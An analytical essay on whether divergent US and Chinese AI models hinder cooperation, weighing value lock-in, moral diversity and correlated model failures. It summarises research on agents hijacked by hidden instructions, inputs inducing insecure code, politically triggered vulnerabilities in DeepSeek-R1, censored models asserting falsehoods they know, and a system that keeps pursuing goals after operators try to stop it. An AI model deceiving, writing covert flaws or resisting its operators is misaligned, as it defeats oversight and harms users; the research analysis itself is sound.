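The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about politics far more than today's chatbots do, and each broadcast propaganda to the other's citizens. Yet they banned most nuclear testing in 1963, limited missile defences in 1972 and agreed to scrap a whole class of missiles in 1987. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, scientists from each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Bucknall and colleagues add that in the early 1960s the Americans shared basic designs for the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. An accidental Soviet launch would have killed Americans, and the locks were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

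The inspections of the late 1980s became possible partly because Mikhail Gorbachev was already abandoning much of Soviet orthodoxy. Moscow had rejected an American proposal for mutual observation flights in 1955, and the Open Skies Treaty that finally allowed them dates from 1992, after the Soviet Union had broken up. But Soviet leaders who still held to that orthodoxy reached the agreements of 1963 and 1972. And when the missile treaty of 1987 collapsed in 2019, Russia had not been communist for almost three decades. The United States withdrew because it accused Russia of building a banned missile.

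The Cold War also shows that a state may cheat on an agreement nobody can check. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which had no inspections, and secretly ran a huge programme to make them. AI may resemble that case more than missiles, because satellites could count missile silos, whereas a model is a file that someone can copy in minutes. According to a commentary in Caixin Global, governments can count and stop chips, but they can't stop a model's capabilities from spreading. An AI agreement with real inspections would therefore probably have to cover chips and data centres, and it would do little to control models already in circulation.

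The comparison fails in other ways too. Governments owned the warheads, but private companies own most advanced AI models and would lose sales under a limit. Missile limits also became easier to negotiate once the two arsenals were roughly equal. CAISI's tests put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind the leading American models, and Bessent argued in his CNBC interview that keeping this lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A government that thinks this way has little reason to accept a limit that would let its rival catch up.

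For states with divergent models, the difference between AI and nuclear weapons that matters most is that language models also produce political content, such as answers about Taiwan. American and Soviet negotiators could discuss missiles separately from radio propaganda. But the same language model that might help design a pathogen is also used to learn about Tiananmen, so negotiators would have to separate the two uses themselves.

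### Propaganda or power?

If DeepSeek and Qwen started giving neutral answers about Taiwan, the House committees would lose some of their case, but they could still complain about dependence on Chinese suppliers, copied capabilities and hacking. The models' political leanings don't seem to have determined which ones the committees investigated either. In Ozerov's audit, South Korea's Solar Pro 4 apparently leaned further towards Beijing than four Chinese models did, yet the committees investigated models from China.

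The disputes that remain after Shenzhen suggest the same conclusion. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the major ones concern AI chips and export controls. The US Commerce Department tightened the chip rules three days before the leaders met. The Caixin commentary describes two rival groupings, an American-led one to secure supplies of chips and minerals and a Chinese-led organisation that 29 countries helped set up in July. In May, Washington assured Singapore that joining the American group did not mean choosing a side, but by August it had sent Singapore a letter telling it to choose.

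Washington also objects to binding rules no matter who proposes them. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, responded to the September agreement by warning that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The United States has also asked the G20, which includes its closest allies, to leave AI ungoverned, so Chinese propaganda can't explain its position.

Power and ideology are hard to separate fully. Americans would worry less about a British lead in AI than a Chinese one, in large part because of China's political system. But that difference is between governments, not between their models. Competition for power therefore looks like the main obstacle to cooperation. Divergence between models seems to be a smaller obstacle that makes the competition harder to manage.

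The models' political differences are the smaller obstacle, but they still rule out most agreements on persuasion, complicate common standards, and make it easy for politicians to attack anyone who proposes a joint test with Beijing. They are also the easier obstacle to reduce. American testers could score political answers in a separate report, as they could have done with DeepSeek in 2025. China's regulator is unlikely to drop ideology from its own test, but it could share only its results on hacking and pathogens.

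## What is the danger in one set of AI values for everyone?

The main objection to giving every powerful AI system the same values is that those values could be wrong. This objection rests on the claims that today's values contain serious errors, that powerful AI could make a set of values permanent, and that a permanent error would be a catastrophe. But if Washington and Beijing agreed on one set of values, joint safety tests would be easier, and neither side would have much reason to call the other's models propaganda.

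### Are today's values seriously wrong?

Williams (2015) argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* that present-day society is probably guilty of some large-scale wrong without knowing it, because most other societies have been. The Romans thought themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, but they still owned slaves and crucified people. Williams points out that they could see how much progress they had made but not how much remained, and that people today are in the same position.

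This argument doesn't depend on present-day values being sound. If they are sound, most earlier societies were confident but badly wrong, so confidence is little evidence of being right. If they are unsound, present-day societies are wrong too. A critic could reply that modern societies find their mistakes sooner because they debate more freely and know more than the Romans did. That may well make a serious error less likely, but only while free debate continues.

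Williams also points to the number of ways a society could be wrong. Its treatment of farm animals, prisoners or people not yet born might be a terrible mistake, for example. Suppose there are 20 such possibilities, each with a 5% chance of being a serious wrong. If they are independent, the chance that at least one is a serious wrong is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The figure would be lower if they tended to be true or false together, as they might if several depended on the same question about who matters morally.

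Williams concludes that societies should treat the search for their moral mistakes as urgent and stay flexible enough to correct them quickly. New moral ideas usually begin with a few people. *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026), a blog post by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, describes a draft paper in which Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen argue that society benefits when some people develop unusual moral visions. Most of these visions will be mistaken, but a few, such as early opposition to slavery, turn out to be advances. If every AI system in 1700 had applied the majority's values, none would have helped the first abolitionists make their case.

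### How AI could make values permanent

Until now, no set of values has stayed in power forever. The people who hold them die, the next generation doesn't copy them exactly, and institutions drift away from what their founders wanted. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research nonprofit that studies the transition to superintelligent AI, argues that this change could end. It compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always comes to rest.

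The technical argument comes from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do roughly any mental work that people can. The paper defines value lock-in as a drop in uncertainty about which values powerful actors will hold. Before lock-in, they might end up with any of many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set, and none of them is likely to adopt anything outside it, though their values may still change within it.

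Forethought summarises how a dominant power could use AGI to preserve a constitution indefinitely:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives the AGI the means to do so, for example by making all military and police robots obey the constitution and stop anyone from building robots that don't.
3. It stores copies of the AGI's parameters in several places, so that no single disaster can destroy them all.
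4. It regularly loads an original copy to check that the working versions, which learn and change, still have the same goal.

Human institutions have no equivalent of reloading the original AGI. Judges who interpret an old constitution have the text and some historical records, and they disagree about what both mean. Forethought compares reloading the AGI to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, two of the American founders, and asking them what they meant.

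Other technologies could remove other causes of change. Forethought imagines a Stalin who uploaded his mind and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A government could also design the AIs that made up most of its future population to sincerely approve of it, so it would hardly need police. Individuals might edit their own minds to make a religious or political belief unshakeable. A society that had discovered nearly everything would face no more upheavals from new inventions.

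All of this requires more control over AI than anyone has yet. Chinese models' lean towards Beijing often weakens when they run as coding agents, and an AGI's constitution would not last long if it weakened whenever the AGI took on a different kind of task. If developers never solve safety alignment, values that no government chose may become permanent.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson raises a different objection. He argues that values could last forever only if one power with stable values took over everywhere. He thinks only one scenario comes close, in which a single AI improves itself so quickly that it overtakes everyone else, and he doubts it will happen. Competition might also reward AIs that build better successors without carefully checking that the successors share their values.

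Hanson's objection is a good reason to doubt that any one country's values will become permanent. The objection is weaker if every country's AIs share the same values, because the powers most able to resist those values would already have adopted them. Forethought also describes how values could become permanent without conquest. Two countries could sign a treaty and align all their military and police AIs with it, provided each could inspect the other's systems well enough to be sure they complied. If the treaty contained a moral code, it could make that code permanent in both countries.

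A Forethought author expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good or bad the future could be, mostly through causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. This is one person's estimate, but it implies that ordinary political choices about AI could have permanent effects.

### Would a permanent error be a catastrophe?

The danger would depend on which errors the shared values contained. If the Romans had been able to lock in their values, slavery might have lasted as long as humanity, which would be a catastrophe by any definition. A permanent mistake about farm animals might not count as a global catastrophe, because it need not reduce human wellbeing, but it could still prevent humanity from achieving most of the good it was capable of.

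People in a monoculture might also correct its mistakes. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* argues this for an even more extreme case, in which a few people control a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. It argues that people seldom prevent themselves from changing their minds, and that they would behave better if they were completely secure and could ask a loyal AI for the truth. A worldwide monoculture would have the same security and the same access to the truth. But the paper puts the risk of a very bad outcome at 1% to 10%, which is high when the whole future is at stake, and the estimate assumes that the people in charge would ask questions whose answers they might not like.

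Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* warns that a single ruler or a like-minded group could end up surrounded by people and AIs that agree with everything they say. Several powerholders with different ideologies could at least criticise each other as equals.

People with very different worldviews already agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy, but they may still want incompatible things once they have plenty of health and wealth, which are useful for almost any purpose. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* therefore questions whether this agreement supports some people's expectation that careful reflection will lead everyone to the same good values.

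### How much moral diversity is enough?

*The value of moral diversity* tries to estimate the best number of powerholders, the people who together shape the long-run future. It assumes that they differ about as much as two randomly chosen people do, and that after rapid progress in AI they bid for resources in space at auction.

The model has three types of people. Bodhisattvas, named after the Buddhist ideal of someone who works for the good of all beings, hold the correct values and want to use as much of the universe as possible to promote them. Rivals, who in this model are individuals rather than states, want the same resources for an incompatible purpose, such as keeping space untouched. Easygoers are happy with a good life in this part of the universe and care little about the rest.

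Easygoers bid mainly for nearby galaxies, leaving bodhisattvas and rivals to divide up the distant ones. If there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals with equal resources, the future achieves B/(R + B) of the possible value. With one bodhisattva and three rivals, that is a quarter. With one bodhisattva, thousands of easygoers and no rivals, it is all of the possible value, so a single unusual person can matter a great deal in this model.

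Let *p* be the proportion of people who are bodhisattvas and *q* the proportion who are rivals. For *N* powerholders chosen at random, the average fraction achieved is *p*/(*p* + *q*) multiplied by the chance that the group includes at least one bodhisattva or rival, which is 1 − (1 − *p* − *q*)ᴺ. When *N* is small, each extra person is another chance to include a bodhisattva. Once the group is almost certain to include one or the other, adding people barely raises the average.

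Larger groups are also more likely to include a destroyer, someone who would ruin the future for everyone. A destroyer might start an extremely wasteful race into space, or threaten to destroy the universe to extort concessions and then do it. A single destroyer reduces the value to zero. The table applies the model to one of Forethought's examples, in which bodhisattvas and rivals are each one person in 10,000. The last column adds destroyers at a rate of one in a million, in the middle of Forethought's range.

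| Powerholders | Average value achieved, no destroyers | Average value achieved, with destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 18% |

With these rates, the best number of powerholders is about 27,000. Forethought thinks the rate of destroyers could be from one in 10,000 to one in 100 million, and finds that adding powerholders stops helping at about 10,000. It gives this result less weight than the others because it thinks one person is rather unlikely to be able to destroy so much without being stopped.

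The rate of bodhisattvas is even harder to guess. Forethought multiplies three proportions: the share of people committed enough to doing good (0.1% to 50%), the share of those who reflect in the right way (10% to 50%), and the share of those who also start from the right moral intuitions (1% to 100%). The product is between one in a million and one in four. If rivals are about as rare as bodhisattvas, adding powerholders helps until there are between 100,000 and a million. But if one person in ten is a rival and one in 10,000 is a bodhisattva, the average never rises above about 0.1%, however many people share power.

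Diversity could still help in a world of rivals, because people may share some goals. Suppose each person can spend money on a project only they value or on a moral public good, which everyone values a little for moral reasons, such as the existence of happy people in distant galaxies. Person *i*'s utility is *u*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ + *m* × *y*, where *x*ᵢ is their spending on their own project, *y* is everyone's total spending on the public good, and *m* is how much they value a dollar spent on the public good relative to a dollar spent on their own project.

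A person gets 1 unit of utility from spending a dollar on their own project and *m* units from spending it on the shared good, so someone acting alone does best to fund their own project. If all *N* people agree to spend a dollar each on the shared good, everyone gets *m* × *N* units. The agreement is worth making only if *N* is at least 1/*m*. If people value the shared good a thousandth as much as their own projects, at least a thousand of them must join. With a million people, each would be a thousand times better off than if they had all funded their own projects. Forethought guesses that *m* is between one and one-millionth, so adding powerholders would help until there were about a million.

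People must also be able to make and enforce the agreement, since each would prefer that the others paid. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives an example in which ten billion people share $100 trillion. They spend $99 trillion on the shared good if they coordinate, but nothing is spent on it if they don't or if one person owns all the money. The essay therefore favours spreading power widely under a government that can tax people for goods they vote for, and warns against dividing the world into many independent states that nobody can compel to contribute.

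Diversity should also improve people's thinking. Forethought expects most of the benefit of honest criticism to come from going from one powerholder to tens or hundreds. Adding more, up to about 10,000, might also help by making it more likely that at least one would use AI to search every known moral view, and many new ones, for insights others had missed.

From these estimates, Forethought's author arrives at an optimum of 10,000 to a million powerholders, but describes the figures as very sensitive to guesses and suspects the true optimum is higher. The analysis leaves out fairness and the illegitimate ways small groups tend to take power. It also assumes that each extra unit of resources used well is worth as much as the last, and diversity would probably matter more if that were false. Conflict is a more serious omission for the question of rival states. The author acknowledges that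 diversity makes conflict more likely, but the calculations include only the danger from the destroyer and leave out an ordinary war between two blocs.

### Do two blocs supply that diversity?

In this model, two state-aligned AI systems provide very little of the benefit of diversity. If each bloc acted on a single set of values, the world would in effect have two powerholders, and at the rates in the table they would achieve an average of 0.02% of the possible value. They would fund a moral public good only if each valued it at least half as much as its own projects.

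Counting a whole country as one powerholder is fair only if its people have no say in its AI's values. A bloc in which a million people with different values shared power would supply all the diversity in the model, even without a foreign rival. The variety within each bloc therefore matters much more here than the number of blocs.

Rivalry may well reduce that variety. China already imposes official values on its public AI services. American rules are far looser, but politicians who see AI as a race have a motive to favour a few companies and treat foreign models as a threat. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, warns in *AI Safety Requires Pluralism, Not a Single Moral Operating System* that choosing "national champions" would be even worse for the diversity of AI models than excessive regulation.

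Two blocs could also become permanent monocultures, each with its own errors, without either defeating the other. Forethought points out that a single country could use AGI to lock in its values at home, and that those values could last indefinitely if the country kept a stable share of world power. Each bloc could keep its share if defence became so much easier than attack that neither could ever conquer the other.

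A second bloc would also not protect against errors that both blocs share. Chinese and American models gave similar answers about private morality in Haslett and colleagues' surveys, and both countries farm animals on a vast scale. If farming animals this way is one of the mistakes Williams worries about, people might be as likely to overlook it in a world with two blocs as in a world with one. Rivalry offers more protection on questions where the two governments disagree, such as what a state may do to its critics.

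Even so, having one rival is considerably better than having none. Forethought expects honest criticism to improve when power passes from one uniform group to several, even if each is still uniform internally. Having more than one group also reduces the risk of the same error everywhere. Suppose any set of values has a 50% chance of being seriously wrong. A single set for everyone then has a 50% chance of being wrong everywhere, but if two independent sets each govern half the world, the chance that both are wrong is only 25%.

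However, the chance that at least one half of the world is wrong rises from 50% to 75%, and on average half the world is wrong either way. Rivalry therefore reduces the chance of total failure without improving the average outcome, unless the half that is wrong can learn from the other.

Rival states sometimes learn from each other's criticism. In 1952 the US Justice Department urged the Supreme Court to end racial segregation in schools, partly because discrimination gave Soviet propagandists useful material. The Soviet Union had a poor human rights record itself, but it had an interest in pointing out a real injustice. This kind of pressure works only if the criticism gets through and the government cares what others think. A state that filtered its AI systems and designed its citizens to approve of it might be immune to such pressure.

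### Could AI share a minimum instead of a full set of values?

One compromise between a monoculture and complete variety is to require only a few standards of every AI system. Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position* for a "floor" of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Competence is the goal, and the other three limit how an AI may pursue it. Developers could test each against something other than popular opinion. They could test accuracy with forecasts and known facts, competence by results, and honesty by comparing a model's stated confidence with its internal probabilities. Lawfulness means not helping anyone get around predictable rules that apply equally to all, for example by bribery.

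Kazeev and Phan object to training AI on a population's existing values, because majorities hold many harmful ones. About 80% of children aged 2 to 14 worldwide suffer violent discipline in a given month, and fewer than half of survey respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said accepting a bribe at work was never justifiable. Richer countries have the problem too, since 68% of Europeans agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services.

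Above the floor, they would allow two kinds of variety. Models could adapt to local language, manners and customs. They could also give different advice where reasonable people disagree and no outside test settles the matter, such as how far to rely on one's family in old age. But a model could not treat bribery as acceptable merely because most people in a country do.

The proposal directly affects models aligned to states. Kazeev and Phan distinguish laws that require a model to leave something out from laws that require it to say something false. A model can obey the first kind honestly by omitting as little as possible and disclosing that the law limits its answers. Under the second kind, it should refuse to discuss the subject if the law allows silence. If the law doesn't, the developer has to violate the floor or leave the country.

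A Chinese model could therefore stay above the floor if it declined to discuss Tiananmen and explained why, but not if it denied the evidence of detention camps in Xinjiang. But China's cap on refusals covers some questions about history and the political system, so developers there may not always be free to have a model decline. China would probably have to change its rules before its companies could accept the floor.

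One objection is that the floor reflects Western Enlightenment values. Kazeev and Phan accept that any defence of it comes from within some tradition, but reply that each item can be checked against something outside that tradition. For example, a false statement about a vaccine is false in every culture. This reply is convincing for accuracy but weaker for moral questions, because Kazeev and Phan themselves say that values such as those about gender roles have no outside test. By that standard, it would seem that models may differ on these values, yet Kazeev and Phan also object to a model that reproduces a population's misogyny. Requiring accuracy and honesty can stop a model from lying about women, but it doesn't show that women should have equal rights.

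Pluralists argue that nobody should have the authority to impose one moral code on all AI. The R Street Institute calls such authority the biggest danger and would let general-purpose models develop different moral characters, as long as what they do is legal. It points out that even professional ethics differ: a doctor must admit a mistake to the patient, while the doctor's lawyer advises saying nothing. It also argues that one design flaw could spread through every system built to the same code. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, adds that a system is always aligned for someone. Institutions therefore have to keep deciding whose interests count, and the people affected need a way to challenge those decisions.

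A single model can also offer some variety. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) describes three ways to do this. If a user asks whether adults should house their elderly parents, an "Overton" model gives the whole range of reasonable answers. A steerable model answers from whichever perspective the user requests. A distributional model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does, so if 70% of that population says yes, the model answers yes 70% of the time.

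Whoever controlled a single model used by everyone would decide which moral views counted as reasonable, and could later remove some of them. Having separate developers makes such removal harder. However, a user who could ask the single model for several moral views might encounter more variety than someone choosing between a model aligned with Beijing and one aligned with Washington.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. R Street wants AI to obey the law, and Kazeev and Phan want the floor to have public versions that critics can challenge. Shared accuracy seems the part of the floor least likely to make a moral error permanent, because people often need facts to discover they were wrong. British abolitionists, for example, won support by documenting conditions on slave ships.

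Lawfulness is riskier. In the United States, the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 made it a crime to help someone escape from slavery. Kazeev and Phan say that respect for the rule of law doesn't mean obeying every statute, but they don't give a test for which ones an AI may disobey. If every AI system had the same duty to obey the law, a government that passed such a law today could stop people from getting AI help to resist it.

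## Do several rival systems protect against AI failure?

AI systems can cause a catastrophe even if nobody gives them the wrong values. A system might miss the first signs of an epidemic, obey instructions an attacker hid in an email, or keep pursuing a goal after its operators try to stop it. If American and Chinese systems fail at different times and for different reasons, one may still work when the other doesn't.

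Having several rival systems lowers the risk of a catastrophe that happens only if all of them fail, but raises the risk of one that a single failure can cause. If two rival countries each use their own AI to search hospital records for new diseases, and share any alarm, the world misses an outbreak only if both systems miss it. But a terrorist who wants help making a pathogen needs only one model with weak safeguards, and a second model gives them another chance to find one.

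### A calculation with two systems

Suppose two systems each have a probability *p* of failing dangerously, and their failures have a correlation *r*. When *r* is 0, one system's failure makes the other's no more or less likely, and when *r* is 1, either both fail or neither does. The probability that both fail is *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*).

With *p* at 0.1 and *r* at 0, both systems fail 1% of the time and at least one fails 19% of the time. With *r* at 0.5, both fail 5.5% of the time and at least one fails 14.5% of the time. A shared weakness therefore makes it more likely that both systems fail but less likely that at least one does.

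When only one of the two systems fails, the other may be able to contain the damage, for example by detecting and blocking a cyberattack. Let *s* be the chance that it can't. Assume that a world with a single system suffers a catastrophe whenever that system fails, which happens with probability *p*.

If *b* is the probability that both systems fail, exactly one fails with probability 2(*p* − *b*). The probability of catastrophe with two systems is then *b* + 2*s*(*p* − *b*). This is lower than *p* only if *s* is below one half, whatever *r* is. Correlation affects only the size of the difference the second system makes.

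That result assumes that each of the two rival systems is as reliable as a single system would have been. If political training raised *p* to 0.15 and *r* were 0, two systems would be safer than one with *p* at 0.1 only if *s* were below about 0.30. That threshold now also depends on correlation, as the table shows.

| *p* for each of two systems | *r* | Both fail | At least one fails | Two systems beat one with *p* = 0.1 if *s* is below |
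|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 1% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% | 0.50 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 2.3% | 27.8% | 0.30 |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 7.4% | 22.7% | 0.17 |
| 0.15 | 0.5 | 8.6% | 21.4% | 0.11 |

If political training made only one of the two systems less reliable, the limit on *s* with no correlation would be about 0.39.

None of these figures is an estimate, because nobody knows how likely a catastrophic AI failure is. The assumption about the single system also makes two systems look safer by comparison, since people could sometimes shut down a lone system before it did much harm. The calculation is useful mainly because it separates three questions that evidence might help answer: how often systems fail together, how reliable each one is, and whether one can contain the other's failure.

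### How often do models fail together?

Language models from different companies make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options.

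Models from the same company agreed more, and so did models with the same basic design in a larger set of 349. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This gives less reason to hope that models will fail in more varied ways as they improve.

The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not the *r* of the calculation. Two models that rarely fail together could still give the same wrong answer whenever they do. Kohli (2026) measured *r* in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* by asking nine American, Chinese and French models whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the one that most of 100 people had chosen.

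The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Kohli calculates that the nine models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. By the same formula, two systems with this correlation provide about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. Ambiguous sentences don't fully explain the result, because on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models still provided only as much information as 2.7 independent ones.

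Using models from different developers made little difference. Pairs from the same developer had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for other pairs. Claude and Gemini were the most similar pair, at 0.60, but France's Mistral and China's DeepSeek were nearly as similar, at 0.56.

A lower correlation also helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used the same formula in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* to study how often two models both accept a false claim, which matters when one AI checks another's work. They tested 15 open-weight models from five families, only one of which, Alibaba's Qwen, is Chinese.

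When the researchers inferred the models' judgements from their internal activity, the correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another method of reading the internal activity, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family.

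This is because about half of the joint errors came from the formula's *p*² term, which doesn't shrink when the correlation does. Individual pairs differed far more than the averages did, ranging from 0.5% to 29%. Making each system more accurate would therefore probably prevent more joint failures than choosing two from different countries.

With more than two systems, even an accurate value of *r* can understate how often they all fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave the same 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.7. All 67 models failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%). The correlations between pairs of models predicted that this would happen on only 2.3% of problems.

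Chen's explanation is that every model fails on the same few problems, which correlations between pairs of models don't capture. If 5% of dangerous situations were like that, a hundred AI systems in a hundred countries would still all fail together in that 5%.

Seventeen is a small number of problems, and because an automatic marker compared the answers, a flaw in the marking could make it look as if all 67 models had failed. But Chen also found joint failures on hard programming problems. Chen found none on multiple-choice science questions, perhaps because some model usually guesses correctly. Real emergencies don't come with answer options, and when Chen removed the options from 79 of the science questions, every model tested failed on the same ten.

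Attackers can also deliberately make several systems fail together. *NameTrap* (2026) found that inputs designed to make one coding model write insecure code often worked on others, including when the inputs were designed for American models and used on Chinese ones.

Shared data and methods probably explain much of this similarity. Developers everywhere train on overlapping web text and use similar designs. If Chinese companies also train on American models' outputs, as American companies allege, their own models may copy mistakes along with skills.

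All of these studies measured ordinary errors, and dangerous failures may be more or less correlated than wrong answers to exam questions. One reason to fear they are more correlated is that a common safety training method might have a flaw that appears only in very capable systems, so every developer who used it could run into the flaw at around the same time.

### Does political training make a model less reliable?

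The best-known evidence that political training has side effects comes from AI-written code. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike reports giving DeepSeek-R1 50 programming tasks. It added irrelevant details about the client, such as "based in Tibet" or "run by Uyghurs", and ran each version five times. An AI judge scored the code for security and agreed with a human expert on 91% of a sample of 85 answers.

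When prompts included no added details, 19% of R1's code had serious vulnerabilities, close to the 16% that Lawfare reports for a Western open-source model. When the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%. In a related test, R1 repeatedly built a Uyghur community website with serious security flaws. One version let anyone open the page for managing users' accounts without logging in. A football fan club's website had much milder flaws.

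R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, in 45% of cases. Before refusing, it often wrote out a detailed plan for the task. A client who is refused at least knows to go elsewhere, but one who receives insecure code may not notice the flaws until someone exploits them.

The Tibet figure is less reliable than it looks. It is based on 250 answers. About 68 were vulnerable, compared with about 48 expected at the normal rate. CrowdStrike tested 121 combinations of details, so some would show high rates by chance. But it also reports statistically significant effects for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong.

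The cause is unknown. CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably did not train the model to write bad code for these groups. It suggests that political training may have taught R1 to associate the groups' names with something negative, which then affected the code it wrote.

Other security problems in Chinese models are harder to blame on politics. In 2025 CAISI tested whether attackers could hijack AI agents with hidden instructions. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow the instructions as agents built on leading American models. But in 2026 CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, from another Chinese company, and none succeeded. Both companies have to satisfy the same political rules, so those rules alone can't explain DeepSeek's weakness. Differences in skill, money or attention to security seem more likely causes.

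Political training can also make a model look safer than it is. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) measured how often 19 models agreed to write material for political influence campaigns. Chinese models agreed less often than most Western ones, which could indicate good safeguards.

The researchers then used 50 true statements critical of China, such as that its army violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests. DeepSeek V4 Flash's rate of agreement was 96% for harmless material but 18% for these statements, and Kimi K3's fell by 64 percentage points. Ten of the models changed by less than 10 points. Some of the apparent caution of DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models was therefore censorship, so estimating *p* from refusal rates would give too low a value.

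### Does trained falsehood spread?

Training a model to give false answers about Tiananmen may make it less honest about other things, including its own behaviour. This is a more serious worry than insecure code, because developers who test a model for dangerous tendencies rely partly on its answers about itself.

Some Chinese models contain facts that contradict their answers. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions about subjects such as Falun Gong and the Uyghurs. The models often gave false answers but occasionally gave correct ones, so the facts must have been in their parameters. When the researchers asked the models to judge whether their own earlier answers were true, the models did almost as well as an uncensored model.

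Ignorance therefore doesn't fully explain the false answers. The researchers picked questions that Qwen3 answered badly, so their results can't be used to estimate how often it gives false answers in general. Still, they show that training can produce a model that asserts things it would itself classify as false. Safety researchers worry about this pattern in a model hiding a dangerous ability.

Experiments on non-political subjects show that dishonesty can spread from one subject to others. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) both mix bad answers, for example about medicine, into an ordinary training set and then test the model's honesty on other subjects. The 2026 paper reports that bad answers in 1% to 5% of the training examples were enough to cause substantial dishonesty in unrelated areas. A model's political training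 could easily make up that share of its examples.

Bad behaviour may spread less from political training because commercial models are also trained on a great many correct answers. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that a small amount of further training on correct answers could suppress bad behaviour that had spread from training on insecure code, even when the correct answers were about a different subject.

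When Casademunt and colleagues trained the Qwen models to be honest about unrelated subjects, the models also gave more truthful answers about the censored subjects, though no method they tried removed all the falsehoods.

Audits of Chinese models suggest that any spread is limited. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared DeepSeek-R1 with mostly Western models on 100 sensitive questions about China and 100 about the United States. R1's answers stood out only on the China questions. CEIAS found official slogans in answers about other countries' politics, but they were mostly absent from answers about cultural, economic and technical topics.

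These audits examined what the models said about the world, but not whether they would admit to cheating on a task. No published experiment seems to have tested whether political training in particular causes general dishonesty. Researchers could test this by giving two copies of a base model the same post-training, except that one copy would also learn a government's account of sensitive events. They could then compare how honestly the two copies report mistakes in their own code.

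CrowdStrike found that a version of Meta's Llama trained on R1's outputs often showed the insecure-code effect even more strongly than R1 did. Casademunt and colleagues left this model out of their study because it stated falsehoods much less often than R1. Either a side effect of political training can persist after most of the false statements are gone, or something other than political training causes the insecure code. In the first case, a developer who checked only for propaganda would miss the side effect.

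### Is political difference also technical difference?

Two models could disagree about Taiwan and still share nearly every technical weakness. In that case, political divergence would do little to lower *r*.

Research on the insides of Chinese models suggests that their political difference is fairly shallow. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* reports that Qwen2.5's internal activity stood out only on questions sensitive to China. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies a "Chinese government alignment feature", a pattern of internal activity, in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. If one such pattern accounts for much of the political slant, the rest of the model could be similar to other models.

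The slant doesn't even extend to all political subjects. *AuAu* (2026), a set of tests for authoritarian attitudes, found that models from authoritarian countries gave authoritarian answers no more often than other models did, at least in English. In the audit of R1, the version hosted on Amazon's cloud answered questions about China much as the Western models did. Because this difference disappears when the host changes, it is unlikely to protect anyone from a flaw in how the model reasons.

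The general argument for variety is still good. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that civilisation has survived shocks partly because its many peoples and institutions fail for unrelated reasons. They compare this to an ecosystem in which some species do well when others do badly, and warn that relying on a few AI companies is like relying on a single crop. In late 2025, three companies held an estimated 88% of the market for language models that businesses access online. When people hand their decisions to a few similar models, the models' shared errors replace the varied mistakes those people would have made themselves.

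This argument supports rival systems only to the extent that they fail for unrelated reasons, and the studies of correlated errors give reason to doubt that they do. The remedies that Chin and colleagues propose also don't depend on rivalry between states. They suggest stricter duties for the most important AI companies, like those regulators imposed on the largest banks after the 2008 financial crisis, and support for new competitors.

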